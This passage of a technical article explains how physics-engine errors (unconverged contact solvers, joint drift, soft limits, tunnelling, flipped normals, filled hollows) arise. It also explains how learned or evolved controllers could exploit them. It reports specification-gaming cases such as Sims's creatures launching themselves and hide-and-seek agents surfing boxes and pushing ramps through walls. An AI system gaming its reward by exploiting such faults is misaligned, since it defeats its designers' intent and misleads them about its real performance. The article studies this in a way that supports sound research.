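| 10 | 61% | 49 |
| 100 | 9% | 463 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 4,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 4.6 million |

All of these figures are for a solver that starts from zero. With the heavy box at the bottom, the factor is close to zero and a few sweeps are enough.

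Le Lidec and colleagues tested the extreme case, a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, with a limit of 10,000 iterations. The methods that solve one contact at a time (PGS and RaiSim's solver) reached the limit without converging and produced unrealistic motion. They failed because, according to the formula, 10,000 sweeps would support only about 10 kg of the upper cube. Methods that solve all the contacts together held the stack.

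Robots don't need to stack such cubes, but problems begin at much smaller mass ratios. In *CRISP*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) stacked 10 cm blocks so that each was 10 or 100 times heavier than the one below. In Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX, the stack bounced slightly at a ratio of 10 and became unstable at 100. It stayed stable at both ratios in CRISP, the researchers' own simulator, so the comparison was not independent. They think the limited accuracy of Isaac Sim's solver probably caused its failure.

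MuJoCo oscillated in the same test, especially at the higher ratio. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its softened contacts. Their explanation is plausible because, by the formula for resting depth, a heavy box resting on one with a hundredth of its mass would sink about 2 cm at MuJoCo's default settings. Softening the contacts lets the solver converge quickly, but in the solution it reaches, the light box can barely hold the heavy one up.

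The same problem affects joints when an engine treats them as constraints. Tsounis, Grandia and Bächer (2025), in *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops*, fixed a 1,000 kg box to a 0.1 kg box below it and dragged the pair along the floor. The contact-by-contact solvers underestimated the force in the joint so badly that the upper box drifted into the lower one. In further tests with many pairs of masses, these solvers did better when the masses were equal or the upper box was lighter, and they performed poorly at mass ratios above about 1,000.

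### Starting from the last answer

Contact forces usually change little from one step to the next, so most engines use the previous step's forces as the first guess, which is called warm starting. *GS-Playground* (2026), which describes a simulator for robots that learn from camera images, reports that warm starting typically cut PGS from over 50 iterations to fewer than 10 in stable stacks. A solver limited to a few iterations per step can then spread the work over many steps.

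Warm starting helps least when the load changes suddenly, as when two stacked boxes with a mass ratio of 100 land on the floor. With zero restitution and ten sweeps per step, the solver finds only 9% of the force needed to stop the upper box in the first step, so the pair sinks into the floor. The force then builds up. By the time the upper box stops, after about five steps, the force is far too large, and ten sweeps can't remove the excess. Without any overlap correction, the calculated rebound speed is about 60% of the landing speed.

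The unfinished solve acts like a spring that is not in the model. It returns about 37% of the landing energy, when it should return none. The bounce as a whole still loses energy, so an energy balance over a full stride would miss this error. A balance for each time step would show the energy rising again after the upper box had stopped.

MuJoCo has a safeguard that should prevent most of this rebound. Before solving, it compares the previous step's forces with zero forces and starts from whichever gives the lower value of the solver's objective function. Once the box has stopped, zero forces are the better starting point.

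### Forces that cancel out

A box resting on four corners has more contacts than it needs for support. If the forces at two diagonally opposite corners each rise by 1 N and the forces at the other two each fall by 1 N, the total force and torque on the box don't change, so nothing in PGS removes this pattern.

Friction forces can cancel in the same way. In Le Lidec and colleagues' dragging test, the contact-by-contact solvers produced sideways forces that stretched the cube while it was still sticking to the floor. These internal forces pulled the contact points against each other but summed to zero. Under the exact laws they vanished once the cube began to slide, but they persisted with RaiSim's model. Tsounis and colleagues found the same uneven forces under a resting 1 kg box. When they added softening like MuJoCo's, every solver spread the load evenly.

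Nearly redundant contacts also slow PGS down. If the two edges of the tall box were closer together, with a coupling of 0.99, ten sweeps would leave 82% of the force error. But the closer the contacts are, the less the body moves when the force is split wrongly between them.

Le Lidec and colleagues point out that internal forces leave the simulated motion unchanged but may not match what a force sensor would measure. The mismatch matters if a controller reads foot forces or is penalized for high ones. An engine that always processes the left foot first could give that foot consistently higher readings, and a policy could learn to rely on the difference.

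### Solvers that treat the contacts together

Newton's method updates all the contacts at once. MuJoCo's version searches for the joint accelerations that minimise an objective function. At each iteration, it approximates this function by a quadratic and moves towards the quadratic's lowest point by solving linear equations that include the coupling between contacts. For the two-edge box with softened contacts, one iteration would give the answer as long as neither contact opened. Newton has replaced PGS as MuJoCo's default and, according to the documentation, "appears to be better in every way". However, Le Lidec and colleagues note that this formulation only works if R is greater than zero, so it can't model perfectly hard contact.

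The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits the contact problem into two easier calculations and repeats them. The first finds forces for all the contacts together and ignores the friction cones. The second moves each force to the nearest point in its cone. A running correction tracks the difference between the two sets of forces and gradually brings them together. Each iteration takes less computation than one of Newton's method because the main matrix stays the same, so the solver usually has to factorise it only once.

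In Tsounis and colleagues' dragging test, even ADMM failed to reach the very strict tolerance within 10,000 iterations, but the boxes still moved correctly. Missing a convergence target therefore doesn't prove that the physics is wrong. Tsounis and colleagues also found that ADMM was more sensitive to the mass of the heaviest body than to the mass ratio.

Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS), an option in PhysX, still corrects one constraint at a time. It divides the timestep into shorter substeps, sweeps through the constraints once in each, and updates the constraint errors as the bodies move. Gravity and the motors add less velocity in a short substep, so each sweep has less to correct, and the next sweep can respond to any overlap it leaves. But G does not depend on the timestep, so TGS does not remove the coupling that makes heavy stacks hard to solve.

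PGS remains popular because it is fast on easy problems. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated robots being pushed while standing and a ball dropped into a robot hand, and found that PGS reached moderate accuracy quickly. It was faster than the Newton-type solvers when all of them started from zero, but warm starting greatly reduced that advantage. On harder problems, its accuracy stopped improving before it reached high precision.

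### What a controller could gain

None of these solver comparisons involved training a controller. They show that unconverged solutions produce wrong forces and motion, but the claim that a policy would learn to exploit these errors is only an inference.

A solver is likely to stop before it converges when heavy fingers grip a light object. If each finger has an effective mass of 1 kg and the object weighs 10 g, ten sweeps starting from zero force produce less than a fifth of the force needed to stop the fingers closing. The fingers sink into the object, and the engine may then eject it, as happened to the cube in Frizza's gripper. In a lifting task, the error would more likely hurt the controller than help it, because too little normal force also means too little friction. Abuelsamen found that overlap measurements are lacking, so there is little evidence of how large such errors are in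 practice, apart from a 2015 grasp test of five engines.

A policy could also learn to reach poses that the solver handles badly. Tsounis and colleagues dropped a chain of two boxes and a sphere, all of equal mass, which landed upright and later collapsed into a heap. For the two solvers that did worst, constraint errors grew exactly when the solver reached its iteration limit. PGS was also the solver that ran out of iterations when Le Lidec and colleagues' four-legged robot crossed rough ground. The size of the error therefore depends on what the robot is doing, which a policy controls. A hopping robot that landed on a light loose board might get back some of its landing energy from the false spring described above, and training would reward it for finding the board.

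Some ejections start with an error in collision detection rather than in the solver. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined a can that PhysX threw out of a basket in RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot manipulation. With no robot present, PhysX ejected the can in 91% of 300 starting poses, and the rate was still 90% when the can's mass or the number of solver iterations was changed. Collision detection had produced a false contact that placed the can deep inside the basket's wall, and the solver threw the can out by correcting this nonexistent overlap within one step.

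Measuring the solver's error directly is a better way to tell such cases apart. MuJoCo can do this at every step by working backwards from the computed motion to the forces that should have caused it, then comparing these with the forces it applied. A mismatch means the solver is not converging well. A mismatch that grew during training would be good evidence that the policy had learned to exploit unfinished solutions, especially if it peaked when the robot gained reward.

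## Joint drift and joint limits that give way

A simulated leg can pull out of its hip without anything breaking, depending on how the engine represents the robot's position.

In maximal coordinates, every link has its own position and orientation. A joint is then a constraint, a set of equations that the positions and orientations of two links should satisfy, and the solver has to find forces that keep them satisfied. Two bodies can move relative to each other in six ways, and a hinge allows only one of them, so it takes five equations. Reduced coordinates consist of the torso's position and orientation plus the joint angles, from which the engine computes where each link is. For a four-legged robot with 12 hinges, an engine tracks 78 velocities and 60 joint equations in maximal coordinates, but only 18 velocities and no joint equations in reduced coordinates.

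No values of those 18 numbers describe a dislocated leg. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) gives this as one reason why roboticists prefer reduced coordinates. Erez, Tassa and Todorov developed MuJoCo, which uses reduced coordinates.

Maximal coordinates also have advantages. *Dojo* (2022), which describes an engine that uses them, notes that they lead to large but sparse systems of equations that a program can solve efficiently. *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates* (2023) adds that they treat joints and contacts uniformly. Maximal coordinates also conserve momentum better. When Erez and his co-authors simulated a humanoid floating in space, its total linear momentum drifted more in MuJoCo, which uses reduced coordinates, than in the engines that used maximal coordinates. A robot simulated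 in reduced coordinates can't separate at its joints, but it may speed up slightly in mid-air with nothing to push against.

### A pendulum that grows

Take a 1 kg weight on a light arm 1 m long, turning at 5 rad/s about a fixed pivot, with no gravity and a timestep of 10 ms. The solver makes the weight's velocity, 5 m/s, exactly perpendicular to the arm. The engine then moves the weight 5 cm in a straight line along that velocity. Its distance from the pivot becomes √(1² + 0.05²) = 1.00125 m, so the arm is 1.25 mm too long. For an arm of length L turning at Ω, one step adds about

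$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,L\,(h\Omega)^2 .$$

The next step starts from the longer arm and lengthens it again. After one second the arm is 11 cm too long. This is called constraint drift, and it happens even when the solver satisfies its velocity equations exactly.

Engines usually counter drift with the same position correction they use for overlapping bodies, removing a fraction β of the error per step. With β = 0.2, the pendulum ends up about 6 mm too long, the point at which each correction cancels the new stretch. Halving the timestep cuts the error to about 1.5 mm.

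The correction adds energy to the weight at a rate of 3.1 W, because it draws the weight inwards at 0.125 m/s while the arm pulls with the 25 N needed to keep the weight circling. A freely turning pendulum gains no net energy from this, because the drift moves the weight outwards, which slows it and removes energy at the same rate. If an engine instead moves the weight back without changing its velocity, it doesn't restore the energy lost to drift, and the pendulum loses 20% of its energy in the first second.

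A controller can exploit joint drift when the correction adds more energy than the robot lost as the joint opened. Suppose a robot with a 40 kg torso and 10 kg of legs lands hard, and the solver stops before it converges, letting the torso sink 5 mm into the hips. The torso loses 2 J of potential energy. With β = 0.2 and h = 2 ms, the correction imposes a separation speed of 0.2 × 0.005 / 0.002 = 0.5 m/s. The floor holds the legs, so the torso moves upwards with 5 J of kinetic energy. As the joint closes, the torso pulls the legs up, and the whole robot leaves the floor at 0.4 m/s with 4 J. The robot has gained about 2 J, and it can gain another 2 J by landing the same way again.

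The correction speed depends only on the size of the gap, not on how much energy went into opening it. At h = 10 ms, the same 5 mm gap would return only 0.2 J, so the robot would lose energy overall.

Someone who suspects this can measure it directly. If λ stands for the joint forces and J for the matrix that converts the links' velocities into relative velocities at the joints, the joints do

$$W_{\text{joint}} = h\,\lambda^{\top} J\,\frac{v_t + v_{t+h}}{2}$$

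of work in one step. Ideal joints do none. A total that stays positive from stride to stride is energy from the joint corrections.

### Error reduction and softness in ODE and Bullet

The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) is a free engine that uses maximal coordinates. One of its two settings for joint errors is the error reduction parameter (ERP), which is the fraction β. According to ODE's *Manual*, the default is 0.2 and sensible values run from 0.1 to 0.8. At 0, the links eventually drift apart. At 1, the engine tries to remove the whole error in one step, but its approximations prevent this.

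The second setting, constraint force mixing or CFM, makes a joint soft by letting it give way in proportion to the force it carries. Together the two settings act like a spring of stiffness k and a damper b, which one can find by inverting the manual's formulas:

$$k = \frac{\text{ERP}}{h\,\text{CFM}}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\text{ERP}}{\text{CFM}} .$$

With the default ERP, the single-precision default CFM of 10⁻⁵ and a 10 ms step, the stiffness k is 2 million N/m, and a joint that carries a 50 kg robot's weight gives by a quarter of a millimetre. But ODE's manual recommends raising CFM as one of the first things to try when a simulation has problems. At a CFM of 10⁻³, the same joint gives by 25 mm.

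The formula for k includes the timestep, so halving the timestep to look for integration errors also makes every joint twice as stiff. A gait that changes in that test might depend on integration errors or on joint stiffness.

Even a constraint that confines a body to a plane drifts in ODE, and the manual includes code that resets the body's out-of-plane rotation after every step. These resets change the motion without applying any force, so the energy balance of a planar walker built this way needs to include them.

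Bullet's hinges also have ERP and CFM settings, and their limits have softness, bias and relaxation settings. Users can confuse these. In *How decide ERP, relaxation and etc in Hinge Constraints*, a thread on the Panda3D game engine's forum, someone whose Bullet hinge behaved unexpectedly guessed that relaxation was ERP. The reply pointed to a separate function for setting ERP and CFM.

Joint errors in Bullet can also affect a controller's readings. Each half of a hinge has its own axis, and Erez and colleagues warn that the two axes may no longer line up. They had to average the axes to measure the joint's speed. A policy trained on such readings receives speeds that no encoder on a real hinge would produce.

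### Spring joints in early Brax

Brax, a Google Research engine for training on GPUs and similar chips, originally used maximal coordinates. Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021) describe in *Brax* how the engine computed the forces and torques needed to hold each joint's two links together, then added these to the contributions from motors and contacts before moving the bodies. The joints were in effect stiff springs. The method suited parallel hardware because each joint's forces could be computed independently. Later versions of Brax added other methods.

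A spring joint has to stretch before it can pull. At an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a hip that carries 490 N stretches by 49 mm and stores 12 J. If the joint has little damping, the simulated robot gets most of that energy back at each hop. A robot with rigid hips can't store the energy there, so its motors would have to supply it. An energy balance that includes the joint springs wouldn't reveal the problem, because energy is conserved. The designer can't simply make the springs much stiffer, because with semi-implicit Euler at h = 10 ms, a joint between two 1 kg links becomes unstable above 20,000 N/m.

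*Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers* names soft constraint handling as Brax's weakness but does not report a policy that exploited it.

### Limits are soft in both systems

Reduced coordinates keep the parts of a knee joined but do not stop it from bending backwards. The joint angle can take any value, so the engine has to enforce its limits with forces. MuJoCo treats a limit as a frictionless contact, which can only push the joint back into its range. The same softness settings apply, with overlap measured as an angle.

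If a motor presses steadily against the stop with torque τ and the limb has moment of inertia I, the formula for a resting contact gives an overshoot of

$$p = (1-s)\,T^2\zeta^2\,\frac{\tau}{I},$$

where s is the impedance, T the time constant and ζ the damping ratio. At the default settings, which MuJoCo's *Modeling* lists, this comes to 0.00002 s² times τ/I. For a motor that pushes with 100 N·m:

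| Moment of inertia (kg·m²) | Effective stiffness of the stop (N·m/rad) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.1° |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1.1° |
| 0.01 | 500 | 11° |

A strong motor on a light limb can therefore hold a posture that the real joint would not allow. Including the inertia of the motor's rotor and gears in the model makes the joint limit stiffer.

A joint goes further past its limit when it swings into the stop. With the motor off, a lower leg with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² that reaches its limit at 20 rad/s goes about 8° past it and rebounds at 2.7 rad/s. The default stop returns only about 2% of the energy.

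A stop like this can still be useful to a controller because it absorbs nearly all of the leg's 20 J within a few hundredths of a second, so the motor does not have to brake. A real leg might stop just as abruptly, but the shock could damage its gears and bearings, which the simulated robot does not have. A reward that penalises motor effort would then favour slamming the knee straight. MuJoCo's modelling guide notes that position servos usually need limits on their target angles to keep the joint from hitting its stops.

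Moving a model between simulators can change how stiff its joint limits are. Newton passes its own stiffness and damping values for joint limits to MuJoCo, which scales them by the limb's inertia. At an impedance of 0.95, a stiffness value of 5,000 produces a limit stiffness of 10,000 N·m/rad on a limb with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², but 1,000 N·m/rad on one with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m².

When a joint in ODE rests at a stop and its motor starts to drive it away, the engine may apply too much force for one step, which ODE's manual says causes "a jumping motion". If the excess were 100 N·m on an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², the joint would gain 10 rad/s in a single 10 ms step. A setting called the fudge factor scales the excess down, but if it is too low, the motor may be unable to move the joint off the stop. Softening the stop doesn't help much either, since the manual says soft stops are meant for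 unpowered joints and do not work as expected with a motor.

Some joint stops also keep the calculation stable. ODE can describe a ball joint's rotation by three successive angles, but this description becomes unstable if the middle angle passes 90°. The manual tells users to set stops to prevent this. If such a stop gives way, the joint reaches the unstable region.

### Closed loops

Reduced coordinates work most naturally when the robot branches like a tree, with one path from the torso to each link. Many robots have closed loops, such as an ankle driven from the shin by two parallel rods. Simulators usually cut the loop at one joint, describe the rest as a tree, and add the cut joint back as a constraint. That joint can then drift or stretch like any joint in maximal coordinates.

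MuJoCo supports loop joints, but in the documentation its developers advise against using them where a tree structure would work, because they make the simulation slower and less accurate. The developers write that building every joint this way amounts to "turning MuJoCo into a gaming engine", but they make an exception for joints that are meant to be soft.

Light rods make the softness worse. A loop joint that carries 500 N and has an effective mass of 0.2 kg opens by 5 cm at the default settings. Raising the impedance to its maximum of 0.9999 reduces the gap to 0.1 mm, so a designer who checks can avoid the problem. The constraint that welds two bodies together also weakens as the twist between them approaches 180°.

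Fast rotation is another source of error. A point on a turning body accelerates towards the centre even at constant speed, and the solver has to account for this acceleration when it computes the force at a joint. MuJoCo does this for the constraints that pin or weld bodies together. If a loop joint held the 1 m pendulum to its pivot, then at 5 rad/s and default settings the joint would open by about 0.6 mm with the acceleration included and about 10 mm without it.

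In an engine built on maximal coordinates, closing a loop just adds another joint. *Kamino* (2026) describes a GPU simulator designed around this, which solves for joints and joint limits as one system. That system also includes the gains of position servos, which keeps the simulation stable. Loops are still difficult for some solvers. According to ODE's manual, users of its faster, iterative solver should avoid loops, but legged creatures can't, because two feet on the ground already close a loop through the floor.

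### Evidence from evolved and trained bodies

The best-documented case is Taylor and Massey's re-creation of Karl Sims's work, in which creatures exploded. Sims used reduced coordinates for his jointed bodies, so their joints could not separate. Taylor and Massey's engine, MathEngine, treated joints as constraints and corrected errors in them with Baumgarte's method. At their usual timestep of 0.05 s, a 1 m pendulum turning at 5 rad/s would stretch by 31 mm in one step.

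Taylor and Massey explain that the solver failed to converge and the integrator then produced wrong velocities. They report no measurements of joint gaps in the creatures that passed their stability checks, so it is unknown whether the successful swimmers and crawlers benefited from smaller gaps. Their later work with newer versions of MathEngine and with Havok, a game engine, suggested that all such engines were unstable in some situations.

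They also describe how Thomas Ray bred creatures in MathEngine by choosing the ones he liked the look of. He selected some whose parts flew apart and then always returned to their proper places, and rejected those that could not recover. This shows that a search can find and keep controllers that repeatedly pull a body's joints open if the selection favours them. Ray selected by taste, and nobody showed that pulling the joints open helped a creature to move.

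There is much less evidence from reinforcement learning. In *Prevent robot going through obstacle showing unstable behaviour*, a question on the support forum for the Gazebo robot simulator, a team training a robot with ODE reported that it jittered after collisions and its joints drifted apart. Changing ERP, friction, damping and solver iterations did not fix the problem. The robot's task was to avoid the obstacle, so the fault probably spoiled training episodes without earning any reward.

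The nearest case for joints driven into their stops is a message from Xue (2008) to the mailing list of SimSpark, a robot-soccer simulator built on ODE. When a joint had passed its limit and a command drove it back, a large force made it jump, and the fudge factor did not fully solve the problem. Xue planned to check the speeds that the soccer programs requested and block any that would push a joint out of range. A program could therefore trigger the jump through its commands, as a learned controller would need to do to exploit it. But Xue doesn't say that any program used the jump to play better, and doesn't mention learning.

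Neither report includes measurements or shows a policy whose reward depended on the fault. The energy calculation for the hard landing shows that a policy could in principle exploit joint drift, but no reinforcement-learning experiment here confirms it. Most engines for jointed robots now use reduced coordinates, so a policy trained today is more likely to encounter these errors at a joint limit or in a closed loop than at an ordinary hinge.

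## Missed collisions and wrong contact geometry

A contact solver acts only on the contacts that collision detection reports. If collision detection misses a wall, the solver computes correct forces for a world without that wall. If a contact has the wrong depth or direction, the solver pushes the body by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, however well it converges.

### How an engine finds contacts

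A scene with 100 collision shapes has 4,950 pairs. Most are far apart, so engines start with a quick test called the broad phase. It puts a box around each shape, aligned with the x, y and z axes, and keeps a pair only if the boxes overlap along all three. Newton, for example, then passes the remaining pairs to a narrow phase, which computes the contact points, the distance or overlap, and the normal (the direction in which the contact force will push).

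A common narrow-phase method is GJK, named after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. It handles convex shapes, meaning shapes without hollows. For two shapes A and B, it uses the set of all differences between their points:

$$A \ominus B = \{\,a - b : a \in A,\; b \in B\,\}.$$

If the shapes share a point, this set contains the origin. If they don't, the distance from the origin to the set is the gap between them. GJK never builds the whole set. It only asks for the farthest point in a given direction u, which it gets by finding the farthest point of A along u and of B against u:

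$$s(u) = \arg\max_{a \in A} u^{\top} a \;-\; \arg\min_{b \in B} u^{\top} b .$$

The method starts at any point of the set and finds the farthest point in the direction of the origin. It keeps up to four such points, finds the point between them that is closest to the origin, and searches again from there. If new points get no closer to the origin, the shapes are apart and the method has found the distance between them. If four points form a tetrahedron around the origin, the shapes overlap.

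GJK can't measure how deeply two shapes overlap, because the distance between them is then zero. The expanding polytope algorithm (EPA) measures the depth instead, starting from GJK's final tetrahedron. It repeatedly picks the face nearest the origin, finds the farthest point beyond that face, and expands the solid to include it. When the nearest face can't move out any further, its distance from the origin is the penetration depth and its direction gives the normal. Together, these describe the shortest shift that would separate the two shapes.

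The Genesis simulator's manual page *Rigid Collision Detection* describes GJK with EPA as widely used, although Genesis defaults to a related method. Beker, Geist and Martius (2026) point out in *LODOS* that this pair of algorithms produces only a single contact point, which engines sometimes extend to a few points at the corners of a polygon. Engines make up for the missing contact patch with artificial torsional friction.

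### Jumping over a wall

These methods examine the bodies at one instant per step. A hand moving at 15 m/s covers 75 mm in a 5 ms step. If the hand is 20 mm thick and the wall is 50 mm thick, they overlap during only 70 mm of the hand's travel. The hand therefore has a 7% chance of being in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next. This is tunnelling. It becomes possible when

$$v\,h > w + L ,$$

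where v is the speed, w the thickness of the moving body and L the thickness of the wall. For a 5 mm rod and a 5 mm sheet, 2 m/s is the limit at this timestep.

Tunnelling adds no energy, so an energy balance does not reveal it. A controller can't change h or L, but it can swing faster. If the reward depends on reaching something behind the wall, training would favour faster swings.

### Normals that point out of the far side

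The hand can pass through the wall even when the simulator detects the overlap, because EPA returns the shortest way out. Once the middle of the hand has passed the middle of the wall, that way is forwards. The hand can first land anywhere in a 75 mm range. The contact normal points back in 35 mm of that range and forwards in another 35 mm, and the remaining 5 mm give no contact.

When the contact normal points forward, Baumgarte's correction at β = 0.2 sets a minimum exit speed of at most 1.4 m/s toward the far side. The hand is already moving that way at 15 m/s, so the solver applies no force. Counting the attempts in which the engine misses the overlap entirely, the hand passes through the wall at full speed 53% of the time. A timestep below 4.7 ms would ensure that the engine detects the overlap, but the timestep would have to be below 2.3 ms to ensure that the normal points the right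 way.

Slower bodies can also overlap far enough to flip the contact normal if they are pressed together. For two 5 mm plates, an overlap of only 5 mm is enough, and a strong gripper can press a light object that far into a soft contact. The engine then pushes the object out on the far side. Designers can prevent this at a floor by modelling it as a half-space, which is solid all the way down and so has no far side.

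A similar error may explain an entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*. In 2015 Jesús Higueras used a genetic algorithm to evolve a creature that would stick to the ceiling, and scored it on its average height. The creature instead used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds. The entry doesn't identify the bug.

Normals can also be wrong on a flat floor built from adjacent tiles. Suppose a foot has sunk 0.37 mm, the resting depth of a free box in MuJoCo, and slides at 0.1 m/s with a 2 ms step. In the step when it crosses a seam, it moves at most 0.2 mm sideways into the next tile. That is less than 0.37 mm, so the shortest way out of that tile is backwards, and the engine treats the seam as a small vertical wall. The foot can push against this wall without being limited by friction, because the engine counts the push as a normal force.

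A wrong penetration depth does as much harm as a wrong contact normal. In RoboTwin, a wrong depth made PhysX throw a can out of a basket.

### Looking ahead within the step

Continuous collision detection calculates when two bodies will first touch. If the hand is 30 mm from the wall at 15 m/s, they touch after 2 ms. For bodies that also rotate, an engine can use an upper limit on the approach speed,

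$$v_{\max} = v + \omega r ,$$

where ω is the rate of rotation and r the distance from the body's centre to its farthest point. The bodies can't touch before d/v_max, so the engine advances them by that time, measures the gap again with GJK, and repeats until the gap is negligible.

For the remaining 3 ms, the engine can either restart the step from the impact, which takes more computation with every collision, or leave the hand at the wall and drop the rest of its motion for that step. Some engines also save time by sweeping each body along a straight line and ignoring its rotation. A 1 m bar spinning about its centre at 30 rad/s has tips that move at 15 m/s, but its centre doesn't move, so the sweep misses any collision caused by the rotation.

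Speculative contacts are cheaper. The engine creates a contact while the bodies are still apart and lets them approach only fast enough to close the gap:

$$v_n^{+} \ge -\frac{d}{h} .$$

This is the Signorini condition from the first section, applied before the bodies touch. For the hand 30 mm from the wall, the limit is 6 m/s. The solver applies the wall's contact force while the hand is still 30 mm away, slowing it from 15 to 6 m/s, so the hand reaches the wall at the end of the step and stops in the next one. This early slowing also weakens bounces. A ball with a restitution of 0.8 would rebound at 4.8 m/s instead of 12, unless the engine stores its original speed.

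A speculative contact acts like an infinite plane through the nearest point of the obstacle, so it can create collisions that should not happen. For example, a small foot swinging horizontally at 10 m/s towards a step, 30 mm short of its edge and 10 mm above it, should pass over the step. But the nearest point is the edge, 31.6 mm away, and the foot approaches it at 9.5 m/s. With a time step of h = 5 ms, the contact limits the approach speed to 6.3 m/s, so the solver pushes the foot away from the edge by the difference of 3.2 m/s. The foot's horizontal speed drops to 7 m/s, and it gains 1 m/s upwards.

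The false contact removes half of the foot's kinetic energy, so again an energy balance wouldn't reveal it. A controller that needs height more than speed could still exploit it by aiming its feet just over the edges of steps. Shortening the timestep to 3 ms eliminates the false contact by raising the limit above the foot's approach speed.

### Hollows that the engine fills

GJK can't detect the hollow in a mug. It uses only the farthest point of a shape in a given direction, and on a mug that point always lies on the outside or the rim. GJK therefore treats the mug as its convex hull, the solid shape that a tightly stretched sheet would form around it. A ball dropped into the mug stops at the rim and appears to rest on nothing.

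Simulators commonly replace a mesh with its convex hull by default, which fills in any hollows. The source code of MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs, uses a convex routine for collisions between two meshes and between a mesh and a box or capsule. The filled hollow can provide support that the real object lacks. The hull of a hammer, for example, fills the corners between head and handle, so a controller could learn to hold the hammer by squeezing these corners, where the real hammer has no material.

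Designers can split a mesh into convex pieces, but this creates more pairs to check. They can also use a signed distance field, a grid that stores each point's distance to the surface, with negative values inside. Genesis uses these fields for meshes with hollows. In *LODOS*, the engine tests thousands of points on one body's surface against the other body's field. The lookup takes the same time regardless of the shape's complexity.

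The *LODOS* engine skips collisions between two edges, because including them would make detection two to four times slower. Bodies can therefore sink millimetres into each other where their edges cross, as when two cubes meet. Beker, Geist and Martius defend the omission by arguing that such contacts are unstable and undesirable in manipulation anyway, that the engine can measure the overlap, and that a controller can avoid it if the designer penalises it. But this relies on the reward to correct an error in the physics. Without the penalty, training does not discourage a policy from wedging two edges together when doing so increases its reward.

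### Pairs that nobody checks

Physics engines skip collision checks between some pairs of bodies by design. The shapes of a thigh and a shin usually overlap at the knee, so contact forces between them would push the joint apart at every step. Designers also often switch off collisions between a robot's left and right legs to save computation.

Letting a walker's legs pass through each other removes a constraint without adding energy. The walker could place both feet on one line under its body, which reduces sideways sway, and swing each leg straight through the other. On hardware, the legs would collide. Replaying the trained gait with collision detection enabled for every pair of body parts would show whether the gait depends on the legs passing through each other.

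Robots with two arms have the same problem. Abuelsamen found that the DexMimicGen system does not handle collisions between the arms, while the DyDexHandover system restarts the episode when the robot hits itself. In a third system, Bunny-VisionPro, avoiding self-collision raised the time for each motion-control calculation from 0.74 to 7.85 ms, even with the robot's shape simplified to spheres. That check runs in the controller rather than the physics engine, but the added time shows why designers are tempted to leave out self-collision checks.

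### Creatures that clapped themselves into the air

When Karl Sims evolved creatures for jumping, he scored them on how high their lowest part rose above the ground. According to the first-hand account in Lehman and colleagues, some creatures struck the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. Sims fixed the error, and later creatures evolved ways of moving that were consistent with the laws of physics.

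The account places the bug in "collision detection and response", so the error may have been in the contact geometry, the force, or both. Geometry errors are likely at corners, because a tiny movement can switch the nearest features of two boxes from one edge or face to another, which changes the direction of the contact normal.

False energy alone would not lift a creature in mid-air. The two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel over the whole body and leave the path of its centre of mass unchanged. Either the creature was touching the ground, and the parts pushed against the ground as they flew apart, or the engine failed to keep the two forces equal and opposite. A momentum check would distinguish these cases. Over each step, the body's total momentum should change only by the step length h times the sum of its weight and the other external forces.

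### The walker that slid on its own legs

The robot that hooked its legs together and slid, mentioned earlier as a possible friction error, comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet. It was supposed to learn to walk. In the clip shown by Krakovna and colleagues, its legs fold into a W under its body and it slides across the screen on its side. Neither their article nor the catalogue gives the exact reward or Code Bullet's response.

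The catalogue names the two-dimensional engine Box2D and attributes the robot's movement to "phantom forces" that arose when one leg clipped into the other. If that is right, the engine was checking the legs for collisions with each other, because otherwise it would have applied no contact forces between them. The more likely fault is then a deep overlap that the engine's repeated corrections never resolved. The corrections would cancel within the body, so they could move the robot only by making its legs push against the ground.

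### Hide-and-seek with broken ramps

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of ball-shaped agents in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers earned the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

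The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Both teams also found errors in the engine. According to captions from OpenAI's blog post on the work, reproduced in *Specification Gaming Examples*, seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, which left the seekers with no way over the walls. Thor Benson (2019) reports in Inverse that the agents pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

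OpenAI counted the ramp tricks as errors in the physics, and its announcement, which The Sociable reproduces, described the agents as using tools "to break our simulated physics". A launch from a ramp can be physically valid, since an agent that runs up a ramp at 3 m/s has enough energy to rise 46 cm. Ramps that pass through walls are harder to explain without a physics error. A flipped normal would fit, because an agent that pushes a ramp into a wall squeezes it much as Frizza's gripper squeezed its cube. But none of these accounts includes contact depths or normals, so the mechanism remains a guess.

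The more famous trick, box surfing, has a different cause. After 380 million games, seekers learned to climb onto a box, grab it and ride it to the hiders' fort. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it touched the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could drag the box along with nothing to push against. Box surfing would work even if the contact calculation were perfect, because the fault is in the rule for applying the agents' movement forces.

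Baker and colleagues penalised some of this behaviour through the reward. In rare cases, hiders had picked up a box and run away from the arena endlessly, so agents that strayed too far outside an 18 m square received a reward of −10. In a simpler version of the arena, both teams also lost reward for taking objects out. The second penalty would discourage agents from removing ramps, but it would not fix the faulty contact or prevent the launches. They report no repair to the contact physics, and list environments without such behaviour as a goal for future research.

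## MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok compared

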